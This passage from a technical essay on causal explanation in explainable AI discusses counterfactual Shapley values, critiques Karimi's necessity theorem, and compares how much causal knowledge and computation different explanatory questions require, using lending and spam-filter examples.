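Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, also think that ordinary why-questions are too vague to answer. In their example, the right answer to why US growth is 2 per cent depends on whether the asker expected 5 per cent or is comparing the US with a country whose economy is shrinking. They replace such questions with a "why query", which specifies the SCM, the outcome to explain, the variables that may appear in the explanation and the known facts of the case. A fuller version also specifies what the asker already knows.

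### Counterfactual Shapley values

Lee and colleagues answer a why query with counterfactual Shapley values. They take a set of variables Z and ask how the output would change if Z had the values it has for some other person, while everything else about the first person's context stayed the same:

effect of Z = the average, over other people u′, of [Y(u) − Y_{Z=Z(u′)}(u)]

If the known facts fit several contexts u, they also average over those contexts. They then use Shapley values to divide the combined effect among all the variables.

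We can calculate these values for the refused graduate from earlier, whose degree led to a low income (U_I = 1) and whose lender looks only at income. If this person had a random applicant's education, half the time they would have no degree, and so a high income and a loan. The effect of education is −0.5. A random applicant's income, with or without that applicant's education, would also get them a loan half the time, so those two effects are also −0.5. Education adds −0.5 if we count it first and nothing if we count it second, so its value is the average, −0.25. Income gets the other −0.25.

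| Method | Degree | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Shapley values | +0.15 | −0.65 |
| Counterfactual Shapley values, compared with all applicants | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Counterfactual Shapley values, compared with approved applicants | −0.1 | −0.9 |

Unlike the causal version, the counterfactual version correctly gives the degree a negative value. In the last row, we compare the graduate only with people who got a loan. Most of them have degrees, so education explains less of the difference. The choice of variables also matters, since education would get the full −0.5 if it were the only variable allowed in the explanation.

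Lee and colleagues prove that their counterfactual values satisfy causal admissibility, which means that a variable gets zero if changing it could not have changed the outcome in any context that fits the facts. The conditional and causal versions lack this property. In one of their examples, a student sleeps well before an exam and gets a high score. Given the facts and the equations, we can infer that she has good study habits and would have done equally well if she had slept badly. Both older versions still give her sleep a value of 0.125, while the counterfactual version gives it zero.

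A variable with a real effect can also get a score of zero if its effects cancel out. Lee and colleagues show that this is a rare coincidence, and suggest reporting the variance of the effects alongside their average to detect it.

The first of two image sets used to test the method consisted of coloured handwritten digits in which hue was strongly correlated with the digit, except that every zero was white. One classifier was trained on the coloured images and another on grey versions. Both were at least 99 per cent accurate. Shifting the hues reduced the first classifier's accuracy to 18 per cent and did not affect the second's, so only the first had relied on hue. The conditional values were the same for both classifiers. The causal values correctly gave hue no credit under the grey classifier, but under the colour classifier they gave it credit even for white zeros. The counterfactual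 values gave hue no credit in either case.

The second set consisted of photographs of faces, and two classifiers judged whether the mouth was open. People often open their mouths when they smile, so one classifier could use smiles as a clue. Lee and colleagues trained the other on data reweighted so that smiling and open mouths were unrelated. For a photograph of the actor Ryan Gosling smiling with his mouth closed, the conditional and causal versions gave the smile a positive value under both classifiers. The counterfactual value was positive for the classifier that could use smiles and indistinguishable from zero for the other. Lee and colleagues then tested 20 images for each combination of smiling and open mouth. When only one of the two was present, the signs of the counterfactual values differed significantly between the classifiers, while the conditional and causal values generally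 didn't distinguish them.

These experiments show that the method can detect differences that the older versions miss. They are weaker evidence for the paper's claim that the explanations are more intuitive, because Lee and colleagues wrote the SCMs behind both sets of images, compared the results with their own expectations, and did not ask other people which explanations they preferred.

The method distinguishes the forest fire from the antidote case without a ranking. When either of two conditions is enough and both hold, each gets a value equal to half the probability that neither would hold in a random case. Forests usually have neither lightning nor arsonists, so the lightning and the match each get nearly ½. If one cup of coffee in a thousand contains poison and antidotes are rare, the antidote gets about 0.0005. The difference comes from P(U), which supports Karimi's possible reply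 about normality. But if professors and assistants are equally likely to take pens, they get equal values regardless of the rules.

Our applicant with two problems gets equal values too. Suppose one applicant in five has a low income and, independently, one in five has missed a payment. Then 64 per cent have neither problem, and each problem gets 0.32. Now suppose a different lender refuses only people who have both problems, and three applicants in five have each problem, again independently. For someone this lender refuses, each problem again gets 0.32. The two applicants have identical scores, although the first has to fix both problems to get a loan and the second has to fix only one.

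## How much knowledge and computation each question needs

A real lender has its predictor, its files and some idea of how education affects income, but not the full SCM. Whether this partial knowledge is enough depends on the question, although the companion to Karimi's sufficiency theorem seems to imply that it never is. Even with the full SCM, computing the answers can take too long to be feasible.

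### The necessity theorem

According to Theorem 4.4, a model that differs from the true SCM in at least one equation or in P(U) cannot answer all six questions accurately and completely.

The result depends on Assumption 4.3, which states that the six questions are "separating", meaning that at least one of them has different answers in any two different SCMs under consideration. The proof follows immediately, because a wrong model differs from the true one, so at least one question has a different answer in it, and Definition 4.1 counts any different answer as wrong. The theorem therefore restates the assumption, and we still need to check whether the assumption is true.

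Karimi's proof sketch shows only that answers could differ. A model with other equations "may induce a different joint distribution", and an intervention in that model "can produce different outcomes". Karimi then concludes that some answer must differ. This doesn't follow, and the lending model with relabelled exogenous variables is a counterexample.

The full proof, in the appendix, is mostly an argument for a weaker claim. For each of the six questions, Karimi argues that someone who knows only the distribution of the data, with no causal information, cannot answer it. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that one needs the complete SCM, because partial causal knowledge might be enough. The argument about Q3 doesn't establish even the weaker claim. Karimi warns that a statistical link between a predictor's inputs and outputs may come from confounding or reverse causation. But anyone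 who can run the predictor can change an input and look at the output, without relying on statistical links.

Karimi does defend the assumption in one paragraph of the appendix, which discusses Markov equivalence classes, the sets of causal graphs that imply the same independences in the data. Karimi argues that two models in the same class must differ in the direction of at least one arrow, so an intervention there will tell them apart. But two SCMs can have identical arrows and different equations, and Karimi's argument does not cover such pairs. For example, no intervention distinguishes the two income equations that gave our refused applicant a 100 per cent and an 80 per cent chance of a loan. A counterfactual question does distinguish them, so they are not a counterexample to the assumption itself.

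Q2, "What underlying factors generate the data?", could still justify the theorem's claim that the SCM is necessary. In Karimi's proof of sufficiency, the answer to Q2 consists of the exogenous variables and the structural equations, so anyone who answers it completely has written down most of the SCM. On this reading, we need the SCM because one of the questions asks for it, which doesn't show that the other five questions need it.

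The words "at least one" in the theorem matter in practice, because a model that is wrong somewhere can still correctly answer the question a particular person asks. Karimi seems to accept this, since he writes that the causal knowledge required depends on the person's objective, and that correlations may be enough to detect patterns or anomalies.

### What data and experiments leave open

The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues is better evidence that we need causal knowledge. To illustrate it, we can reverse the arrow in the lending example so that income affects education: I = U_1 and E = I XOR U_2, with P(U_1 = 1) = 0.5 and P(U_2 = 1) = 0.2. As we found earlier, this model fits the lender's files exactly as well as the original.

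| | Education affects income | Income affects education |
|---|---|---|
| Share of graduates with high incomes | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Share with high incomes if everyone received a degree | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Share of high earners with degrees | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Share with degrees if everyone received a high income | 0.5 | 0.8 |

When we reverse the arrow, P(I = 1 | do(E = 1)) falls from 0.8 to 0.5 because a degree no longer affects income.

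According to the theorem, models that fit the same data typically give different answers about interventions in this way. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) states the theorem in terms of "collapse". Interventional queries collapse to observational ones, relative to a true SCM, if every SCM that matches its observational distribution also matches all its interventional distributions. Counterfactual queries can collapse to interventional ones in the same way. The SCMs for which any such collapse occurs have measure zero, so an SCM picked at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being one of them.

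Experiments can sometimes settle counterfactuals about individuals. Suppose a degree always led to a high income and not having one always led to a low income. An experiment would find high incomes for everyone with a degree and for nobody without one, so we could conclude that a degree would have helped every refused applicant without one. But if even a few people didn't fit this pattern, experiments couldn't settle some counterfactuals.

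Ibeling and Icard prove that, even if we know the order in which the variables occur, no amount of experimental data could verify any assumption strong enough to let us infer counterfactual probabilities from experiments in general. In the lending example, one such assumption is monotonicity, the assumption that a degree never lowers anyone's income. An experiment could refute it by finding fewer high earners among people given degrees than among people denied them. But finding more high earners, as in our example, wouldn't confirm it, because a degree might still lower some people's incomes.

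*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures how much information is missing from observational data. In an example with 21 variables, the first is a coin flip and the next ten copy it. Each of the last ten is 1 exactly when the coin and a chosen subset of the copies are all 1. All 21 variables are always equal in the data, whichever subsets we chose. There are 100 possible links between the copies and the final variables, so 2^100 different models fit the data perfectly. Someone who guesses the results of all single-variable interventions from observations alone has at most a 1 in 2^100 chance of getting them all right, however many observations they have. Ten experiments, one per copy, would identify the correct model, because setting a copy to 0 forces every variable that depends on it to 0.

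Experimental results can be just as inadequate for answering counterfactual questions. Emadi also constructs models that give the same result for every possible intervention, yet specifying their counterfactuals takes a number of extra bits proportional to the square of the number of variables. These examples are designed to make the gap as large as possible, and real systems rarely have 21 variables that always equal one another.

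### When less than the full model is enough

The predictor alone is enough for questions about changes to the form. To find out whether ticking the degree box would have changed a refusal, we run the predictor again with the box ticked. If the predictor uses random numbers, as a language model does, we also need the ones it used in the original run. We don't need to know how people acquire degrees or incomes. Averages over many applicants, including marginal Shapley values, also require the distribution of inputs, which the lender can estimate from its files.

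For many interventions on people, a causal graph and data are enough. In the family-business version of the example, an outside factor influences both education and income. Suppose the form records this factor as F, where F = 1 for the one applicant in five who would earn well only without a degree. We know that F affects education and income, that education affects income, and that nothing else affects both. We don't know any equations. We can still calculate what would happen if nobody had a degree, by taking the two groups separately and weighting them by their size:

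P(I = 1 | do(E = 0)) = P(I = 1 | E = 0, F = 0) P(F = 0) + P(I = 1 | E = 0, F = 1) P(F = 1)

= 0 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.2

This is the true value. The share of high earners among actual non-graduates, 0.4, is misleading because people with family businesses avoid university.

The same calculation fails for do(E = 1). The files contain no graduates with F = 1, so we cannot learn from them what such people would earn. We know that the other 80 per cent would have high incomes, so the answer is between 0.8 and 1. Emadi proves that the data determine the result of every intervention if the graph is known, the exogenous variables are independent and every combination of values has positive probability. If there are hidden common causes, knowing the graph may not be enough.

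*Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) provides general procedures for more complicated graphs. They are complete, meaning that they find a formula whenever the graph and the available distributions determine the answer. If they find none, we need further assumptions or different data.

Someone choosing between actions may need to know even less. In the lending example, the graph shows that education affects the decision only through income, so getting a degree as well as a high income cannot be better than getting a high income alone, whatever the equations are. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) uses this type of reasoning to rule out actions in advance while keeping at least one of the best, and extends it to cases where observations have revealed only part of the graph. The decision-maker then has to try the remaining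 actions and compare the results, which is more practical for a clinic with many patients than for an applicant who will go to university once.

Finding the graph can be difficult too. Karimi points out that learning it from data is NP-hard (a term explained below) and that the number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of variables. Often, though, people already know parts of the graph, such as that this year's loan decision didn't affect last year's degree.

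### Predictors designed to answer counterfactuals

Counterfactual questions about people usually require the equations. Hwang and colleagues ask whether we can avoid needing them by choosing what the predictor may use. They consider questions such as "Given this photograph, would the predictor have labeled the person attractive if they had been smiling?" Formally, the query is P(Ŷ_{W=w} | X = x), where X is the image, W is a feature of the person and Ŷ is the predicted label.

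A class of models is called causally interpretable with respect to a query if any two models in the class that agree on the observational distribution of the features, the image and the predicted label also give the same answer to the query. So for such a class, we can work out the answer from data and the predictor's general design, without knowing the SCM.

A black-box predictor, which predicts the label directly from the image, never meets this definition. Hwang and colleagues prove this for every causal graph of the features and every feature. The image depends on all the features and also on unobserved factors that may accompany them. In their example from earlier, one classifier responds to the smile and another to a hidden factor that always accompanies it, and we cannot determine which one we have from any set of photographs.

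Concept-based predictors, which use named features such as "smiling" instead of pixels, can fail too, although many researchers hoped they would solve this problem. Our first lender uses a named feature, income, and we know its rule exactly. We still can't tell from its files whether a degree would have changed a particular refusal, because the answer depends on the income equation.

The general criterion is simple. Let T be the features that the predictor uses. The class is causally interpretable with respect to changes in W if and only if:

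T ⊆ W ∪ ND(W)

Here ND(W) is the set of non-descendants of W, the features that W does not affect. The first lender passes the test for questions about income but fails it for questions about education, because income is a descendant of education. The second lender, which looks only at degrees, passes for both.

If a predictor passes, answering the query takes two steps. We estimate the features from the image, then change W and classify the result, leaving the other features alone:

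P(Ŷ_{W=w} | x) = the sum, over all feature values t, of P(Ŷ | t with W changed to w) × P(t | x)

This is safe because none of the other features would have changed. We need to know only which features W affects, not the whole graph or any of the equations. We can therefore answer a version of Q6 with much less than the SCM.

To answer questions about smiling, the predictor must ignore anything that smiling affects, such as raised cheekbones, and it loses accuracy when those features would have helped it predict. Hwang and colleagues prove that every list of questions has a single largest set of features that keeps those questions answerable, and that adding questions never enlarges this set.

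They tested this on 60,000 images of coloured digits with a bar at the top, where the digit affects the bar. The most accurate of four predictors used the digit, its colour and the bar, but estimates of how this predictor's output would change with a different digit were very inaccurate. The same estimates were correct for the predictor that used only the digit and colour. Colour affects neither the digit nor the bar, and estimates of how the output would change with a different colour were correct for all four predictors.

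Hwang and colleagues also trained predictors of attractiveness on photographs of celebrities. When they changed "not smiling" to "smiling", the predictor that used only smiling and gender gave consistently higher scores. For predictors that also used cheekbones or an open mouth, the estimates often showed no increase. They count agreement with common sense in favour of their method, but they had no true counterfactuals for real faces against which to check the estimates.

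The trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, which has been called fundamental, holds for someone who has only observational data and knows which features affect which. Someone with the joint SCM would also know how smiling affects cheekbones, and could use the most accurate predictor and still answer every question. The true SCM is therefore worth having, even though we can answer some questions without it.

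### Certifying agreement without finding the true model

We can also keep all the models that fit the data and check whether their disagreements matter. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, propose the following procedure:

1. List the candidate models that fit the observations, and set a limit on the cost of the interventions that we care about. The cost depends on how many variables an intervention changes.
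2. Find an intervention within the limit on which at least two candidates disagree.
3. Carry it out on the real system and discard the candidates that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until no intervention within the limit distinguishes the remaining candidates.

If the true model was on the original list, every remaining candidate now agrees with it on every intervention within the limit, so we can predict the effects of those interventions even if we still don't know which candidate is true.

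Observation alone can't provide this guarantee. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that if one of two candidates is true and they disagree on 40 per cent of the allowed interventions, any method that learns only from observations will have an expected error rate of at least 20 per cent, however many observations it has.

The researchers demonstrated the problem with images of three coloured digits in which the ink's hue matched the size of the number. Image classifiers trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the classifiers disagreed with shape-based labels 26 per cent of the time, the same rate at which hue-based labels disagreed with shape-based ones. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify what each network was responding to.

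The main weakness is that the true model must be among the candidates. Some networks bypassed an internal unit that every candidate used, so certificates about that unit could be wrong with no sign of the error. Twenty extra interventions, chosen at random, refuted 69 per cent of these certificates, so such checks are worth running, but they miss some errors.

The procedure also requires us to repeat the same case under different interventions, with the exogenous variables unchanged. We can easily do this with a network by running it again on an edited image, but we can't observe the same applicant's life both with and without a degree. The hierarchy theorem is therefore a much smaller obstacle for questions about the predictor than for questions about the world.

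### Computing probabilities from the SCM

Suppose again that we have the complete SCM. According to Karimi's sufficiency theorem, it determines the answers, but the theorem sets no limit on how long they take to calculate. Karimi says that many explanation problems "inherit" the computational difficulty of discovering causal models. The difficulties below are separate, because they would remain even if the model were already known.

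Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows such a method for NP-hard problems, and most researchers believe that none exists. These labels describe the worst case, so many individual instances may still be easy.

Counterfactuals are easy to compute when we know the context. Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2002) note in *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach* that if each equation is quick to evaluate, we can find the value of any variable in polynomial time, with or without an intervention. We only need to solve the equations once, in order. This is enough for our refused non-graduate, because we can read the context from the form.

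When we don't know the context, we add up probabilities over all the contexts that fit the facts. Thirty independent yes-or-no exogenous variables give more than a billion contexts. Some models allow shortcuts, but we can't expect one in general. For example, suppose the exogenous variables are n fair coin flips, and Y is 1 exactly when a given logical formula about the flips is true. Then P(Y = 1) × 2^n is the number of ways to make the formula true. Calculating P(Y = 1) in such models is therefore at least as hard as counting the solutions of logical formulas, which is #P-hard.

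Even an observational query can be intractable. A counterfactual query requires far more knowledge, but once we have the SCM, it takes only a little more computation. We can write the equations twice, once as they are and once with the intervention, and let both copies share the same exogenous variables. The counterfactual query then becomes an ordinary query about a model at most twice the size.

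If no SCM is given, the kind of query does matter. Emadi cites Dörfler and colleagues, who studied how hard it is to decide whether any SCM satisfies a given list of statements. They found that, for some formal languages, this problem becomes harder as the statements go from observational to interventional to counterfactual.

Two main methods make the calculation feasible. If the graph is close to a tree, we can add up the probabilities piece by piece, because only a few variables interact at a time. Otherwise we can draw contexts at random and count how often the event occurs. Ten thousand draws usually estimate a probability to within about one percentage point. Sampling works less well for counterfactuals with unusual facts. If only one context in a million fits the facts, we need about ten billion draws to get ten thousand usable ones.

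### Shapley values

The problem is to calculate each feature's Shapley value, given a predictor, a single input and a distribution of inputs. The definition uses every subset of the features, and 30 features have more than a billion subsets.

There is probably no general shortcut for calculating Shapley values. By the efficiency condition, they add up to the predictor's output for this applicant minus its average output, so if we could calculate them quickly, we could also find the average quickly. When each box is equally likely to be ticked or not, the average is the fraction of possible forms the lender would approve, so we could also count those forms. Counting them is #P-hard for an arbitrary predictor, so calculating the Shapley values is too.

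Linear predictors are tractable in the marginal version because of the simple formula mentioned earlier. Decision trees are also tractable if the inputs are independent or we average over a list of records. Each end point of the tree corresponds to a short list of conditions, so we can calculate its contribution separately and add the results.

The conditional and causal versions of Shapley values also depend on probabilities from the world SCM, which can be hard to calculate even when the predictor is as simple as Y = I. In practice, people estimate Shapley values by sampling some of the feature sets or some of the orders in which features join.

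### Actual causes

Suppose we have an SCM, a context and an outcome, and want to know whether a candidate such as "low income" is an actual cause of the outcome. Under Halpern and Pearl's early definition, which resembles the 2005 version, we have to look for a group W of other variables, and values for them, that pass a two-part test. With 30 other yes-or-no variables, each can be outside W, in W with value 0, or in W with value 1, so there are 3^30 possibilities, or about 206 trillion.

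Even checking one of them can take a long time. The second part of the test requires the outcome to still occur no matter which of the remaining variables we restore to their actual values, and there may be a billion selections to check. Eiter and Lukasiewicz report that the problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard problem classes with NP on its first level. Explanations in Halpern and Pearl's sense, which have to work across a set of contexts that the asker considers possible, raise the problem to the third level.

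The modified definition is easier to apply. It holds W at its actual values and has no second part, so we can check a proposed W by solving the equations once. We still have to search for W and rule out smaller causes.

Eiter and Lukasiewicz also found tractable cases. One is a causal tree, in which every variable has a single path to the outcome and a limited number of parents and values. A rule that combines 30 reasons for refusal two at a time, with OR at each step, has this form. Another is a layered graph, in which arrows go only from one layer to the next and the number of variables per layer has a fixed limit. Deleting variables that are irrelevant to the candidate and the outcome may also reduce a large model to a small one.

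This result doesn't make the computation practical for real neural networks, even though they are often layered. The method works backwards through the layers and keeps track of sets of possible settings. A layer of only ten yes-or-no units has 1,024 settings and therefore 2^1024 sets of settings. Real networks have thousands of units per layer, and their values aren't limited to yes or no.

### Circuits

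Circuit discovery is the search for a small part of a network that does the same job as the whole. Its difficulty depends on whether the circuit has to work for one input or for every input.

For one input, checking a circuit takes a single run, but finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard. To see this, suppose an office wants the smallest team whose members together speak every language on a list, which is a known NP-hard problem. We can build a network with one unit for each employee, all of them active, and one unit for each language, which is active if at least one speaker's unit is. The output is 1 if every language unit is active. The smallest circuit that still outputs 1 contains the language units and the smallest team.

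If the circuit has to match the network on every input, even checking that it does is hard. For example, if a network evaluates a logical formula, a circuit that leaves out every unit and always outputs 0 matches it on all inputs only if the formula is never true, and no known method can decide that quickly for every formula. Finding the smallest such circuit combines this check with a search over all circuits.

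The problem is easier if we ask only for a circuit from which no single unit can be removed. For one input, or a short list of inputs, we can try removing units one at a time until no more can be removed. But the result may depend on which unit we remove first. In the earlier network that computes XOR twice, removing h1 first leaves s and t, while removing s first leaves h1 and h2. A fast method of this kind finds one of the many circuits that Méloux and colleagues counted, but gives us no reason to prefer it to the others.

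Karimi lists it as an open question whether approximate answers would take much less computation than exact ones. Sampling can approximate many probabilities with much less computation. For circuits and actual causes, it isn't clear what would count as an approximately correct answer.

### Requirements for each question

The table separates questions about the form from questions about the person where their requirements differ. In describing how much computation each question needs, we assume that we already have whatever part of the SCM it requires.

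| Question | Least knowledge needed | Cost of computing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Q1: distribution of the data | Data for the figures; causal equations to explain them | #P-hard to calculate exactly from an SCM; usually easy to estimate by sampling |
| Q2: underlying factors | The SCM, up to relabelling | None beyond reading the SCM |
| Q3: effect of changing the form | The predictor, plus the distribution of inputs for averages | One run per form; Shapley values #P-hard in general, but easy for linear predictors and, in the marginal version, for trees |
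| Q3: effect of changing people | The predictor, a causal graph and data, if the graph and data determine the effect | #P-hard to calculate exactly from an SCM; usually easy to estimate by sampling |
| Q4: internal mechanisms | The predictor's equations, plus a choice of what counts as a good simplification | One run to find every unit's value; NP-hard to find the smallest circuit, even for one input |
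| Q5: why this decision | The equations and the context, plus a definition of a cause | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy under the early Halpern–Pearl definition; polynomial for causal trees and narrow layered graphs |
| Q6: if the form had been different | The predictor and any random numbers it used | One run |
| Q6: if the person had been different | Usually the world's equations; only a list of what the change affects, if the predictor uses none of those features | Polynomial if we know the context; #P-hard in general if we don't |

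## Giving the answer to a person

Even with the full SCM and enough time to compute every answer, we still have to decide which answers to give the refused applicant, who can't take them all in and already knows some of them. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, what counts as an explanation depends on what the person asking considers possible.

### What the asker doesn't know yet

Let K be the set of contexts that the asker considers possible. If the asker knows the SCM but is unsure of the context, X = x explains an outcome when it meets four conditions:

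- EX1: The outcome happens in every context in K, so the asker already accepts that it happened.
- EX2: In every context in K where X = x holds, it is a sufficient cause of the outcome. This means that it meets AC1 and AC2 of the 2005 definition of a cause, but it may include irrelevant details.
- EX3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets EX2.
- EX4: X = x holds in some contexts in K and not in others, so the asker neither knows it already nor has ruled it out.

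In their example, two arsonists each drop a lit match in a dry forest, which burns down. In one version either match alone would have been enough, and in the other both were needed. The asker knows which version is true but doesn't know who dropped a match.

| Other possible causes of the fire | Either match is enough | Both matches are needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Each match is an explanation | No explanation |
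| Lightning or a campfire | Each match is an explanation | The two matches together are an explanation |

When the fire needs both matches and nothing else could have started it, the asker can work out that both arsonists did it, so there is nothing left to explain. If lightning is also possible, K may include a context in which only the first arsonist dropped a match and lightning burned the forest down. Each match is a cause by itself in the actual case, but the first match alone fails EX2 because it was not a cause in the lightning context. Halpern and Pearl point out that naming one arsonist would only start a search for the accomplice.

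In the loan example, the lender refuses anyone who has a low income or has missed a payment, and the refused applicant has both problems. A debt adviser who knows the rule but hasn't seen the file considers three contexts possible (a low income, a missed payment or both), and under the definition each problem is an explanation. If the adviser then learns that the income is low, the low income stops being an explanation, but the missed payment still is one. The missed payment is useful to know about even though the low income already accounts for the refusal, because a better-paid job alone would not get the applicant a loan. A loan officer who has read the whole file considers only one context possible, so for the officer the refusal has no explanation.

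Often no candidate passes EX2 in every context. Halpern and Pearl therefore allow partial explanations. They measure the goodness of a partial explanation X = x by the probability, given X = x, that it was a sufficient cause. In the earlier example of Victoria's tan, suppose the asker is 90 per cent sure that it was sunny if she went to the Canary Islands. Her holiday there is then a partial explanation with goodness 0.9.

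They also define the explanatory power of X = x as the probability, given X = x, that the outcome would happen and that X = x would be a sufficient cause of it. This uses the asker's probabilities from before the outcome was known. The presence of oxygen can be a very good partial explanation of a forest fire, but it has little power, because there is nearly always oxygen and seldom a fire. A falling barometer predicts rain well but has no power to explain it, because it never causes rain. More detailed explanations tend to have more power but are less likely to be true, and Halpern and Pearl give no rule for weighing power against probability. All these probabilities are the asker's beliefs, which may differ from the SCM's P(U).

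### When the asker doesn't know the model

So far we have assumed that the asker knows the SCM, but few applicants do. In Halpern and Pearl's general definition, K contains pairs of a model and a context, and an explanation has two parts, a statement about how things work and a set of facts. Their example is paresis, a disease that develops only in people with long-standing syphilis, and in few of them. Someone who knows this can infer syphilis from a patient's paresis and needs no explanation, but someone who doesn't know it needs to hear both that syphilis can lead to paresis and that the patient had syphilis.

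A refused applicant, by contrast, usually knows about the low income and the missed payment but not the lender's rule. Taken literally, the general definition gives this person no explanation, because its version of EX4 still requires the person to be unsure of the facts. Halpern and Pearl can't have intended this, since they say that someone who knows about Mr Johansson's job should be told about the link between asbestos and cancer. We could repair the definition by requiring only that the statement and the facts together include something the asker didn't know.

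### Adding the asker to the query

The adviser, the officer and the applicant ask about the same decision, with the same SCM and context, but they need different explanations. If "sufficient" meant that the SCM and the context determine the explanation, this example would refute the claim that the SCM is sufficient.

Karimi can reply that the question was incomplete. The fuller why query that Lee and colleagues propose already specifies what the asker knows, K. Once the query includes K, the SCM determines whether any given X = x is an explanation. I think this reply preserves the theorem as a claim about formal queries. But the lender now has to find out what the applicant knows, and no equation in the joint SCM contains that information.

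*Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, 2020) gives an example in which two people need different explanations of the same fact. Mary, Bob and Tom share a house with a hole in the roof. It rains one night, and in the morning the floor is wet. Bob knows about the hole but slept through the rain, so Mary tells him that it rained. Tom has just come back from a trip and noticed the rain, so she tells him about the hole. If Mary is mistaken about what either of them knows, her explanation may fail even though everything she says is true.

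By Shvo and colleagues' definition, a statement explains a fact to a listener if, after accepting the statement, the listener believes the fact and still has consistent beliefs. Unlike Halpern and Pearl's definition, it allows an explanation to contradict what the listener previously believed. Suppose our applicant is certain they never missed a payment. No context in K then contains a missed payment, so EX4 rules it out as an explanation. Shvo and colleagues' definition allows it if the applicant is willing to believe it. But their definition doesn't require an explanation to be a cause, so a falling barometer would explain the rain to anyone who trusts barometers. The lender needs the SCM to find out which facts were causes, and it needs to know the applicant's beliefs to choose among them.

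### What users ask

Karimi derived the six questions by sorting XAI methods. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists who worked on AI products at IBM to find out what users want to know. They had prepared a "question bank" with nine categories, covering the system's input, output and performance, how it works, why it made a prediction, why it didn't make another, what would happen if something changed, and what changes would alter or preserve the result. The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. They set aside 22 of the others as too specific to one product and grouped the remaining 24 into five new forms of question.

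We can sort the questions by what someone with the joint SCM could do with them.

| | Users' questions | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The SCM answers them | What would the system predict if this entry were different? Does it use this feature? How often is it wrong? | Nothing, provided that the SCM includes the true outcome (such as repayment) for the question about errors |
| The SCM answers them after a choice | Why this result? | A definition of a cause |
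| | Why not the result I expected? | The expected result |
| | What would I have to change? | Costs and possible actions |
| | What are the most important features? | A version of attribution |
| | What is the overall logic? | A level of detail |
| The SCM does not address them | How large was the training sample, and who was missing from it? | A record or model of the training |
| | What do you mean by this term? | A definition |
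| | Is it accurate enough for my purpose? What should I do with the result? | The user's aims and circumstances |
| | How will the system change? | The developer's plans |
| | What has it been like for other users? | Their reports |

Questions about particular predictions came up for every product, and the interviewees often gave them top priority. Most of these questions belong in the middle group. People tend to ask them when a result surprises them, so they usually have another result in mind, but the software may have no record of it. One interviewee complained that LIME could attribute a prediction of poor sales to the boot cut of a pair of jeans without showing whether a skinny cut would have sold better.

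Only three of the users' questions were about what would happen if something changed, which is the subject of Karimi's Q6. People may still have a use for such answers. Few commercial products offered them at the time, and several interviewees saw uses for them after hearing about them.

In Q1 and Q2, Karimi asks what explains the distribution of the data and what factors generate it. Users instead wanted to know how big the training sample was, whether it left out important groups and whether it was out of date. The joint SCM can't answer these questions because it leaves out training.

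When users asked about a system's output, they most often wanted to know how best to use it. An interviewee who worked on supply chains said users need to know why a delivery will be late because the reason determines what they do next. They can do nothing about the weather, but a phone call might solve a smaller problem. An SCM would give the reason for the delay. If it included the call as a variable, it would also give the call's effect.

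These results come from designers at one company, who reported what they thought users wanted. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, recommend that designers collect questions from each product's users before choosing an XAI technique, and provide a guide that matches questions to techniques. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) tested the bank on people using an AI system and found several needs that came up repeatedly but were missing from the bank. If a bank with nine categories of questions is incomplete, Karimi's six questions are unlikely to cover everything users want to know.

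### A correct answer that doesn't help

Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, argue that current XAI algorithms answer only a narrow class of questions. They imagine a user called Alice whose spam filter has flagged an email. She might ask:

- why the filter flagged this email
- how the filter distinguishes spam from other email
- what distinguishes the two in the training data
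- how the filter works
- whether it works like her old filter
- why it disagrees with her
- what makes an email spam at all.

They chose these questions by a thought experiment, so we can't infer how often real users ask them. They conclude that existing algorithms address only the question of how the filter distinguishes spam. These algorithms look for a simple function that approximates the filter and uses attributes people understand. They think the answers to why the filter flagged the email and how it works depend on its training, which most XAI algorithms ignore. Whether it works the same way as the old filter or Alice has a trivial answer, because complex models hardly ever work in the same way as anything else. What makes an email spam is a question about the world. The algorithms address what distinguishes spam in the training data only as a side effect.

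Whether only one question is left depends on how we interpret the others. Renftle and colleagues mention that Alice might want to know which few words would have to change for the email to get through. Counterfactual methods address that question, and anyone with the predictor SCM can answer it. But to explain why the filter disagrees with her, we would also need a model of how Alice judges email. If people disagree about what counts as spam, we can't settle the definition even with a perfect model of the filter and the world's email.

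Their discussion of how the filter distinguishes spam raises a bigger problem for Karimi. The filter's complete mathematical function would be correct but unhelpful, like the full list of a network's equations. It would be long, and some of its numbers may not correspond to anything Alice has a word for. A single bit that records whether the email contains the word "money" is easy to translate, but a numerical summary of the text that matches no concept people have is impossible to translate. The audience matters too, since a system administrator would understand a rule about senders' IP addresses and Alice might not.

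Alice would be better off with a simpler function that approximates the filter, but it would usually be too inexact to meet Definition 4.1.

### Sentences generated from a known model

*Causal Explanations of Structural Causal Models* (Zečević, Dhami and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that turns an SCM into sentences. In its example, Hans is an elderly patient with below-average mobility. In the SCM, age affects diet, both affect health, and health affects mobility. To explain why Hans's mobility is bad, the algorithm works backwards from mobility. It uses "because" for a cause that pushed towards the result, "although" for one that pushed against it, and "mostly" for the strongest. The resulting explanation is that Hans moves poorly because he is in bad health, and that he is in bad health mostly because he is old, although he eats well.

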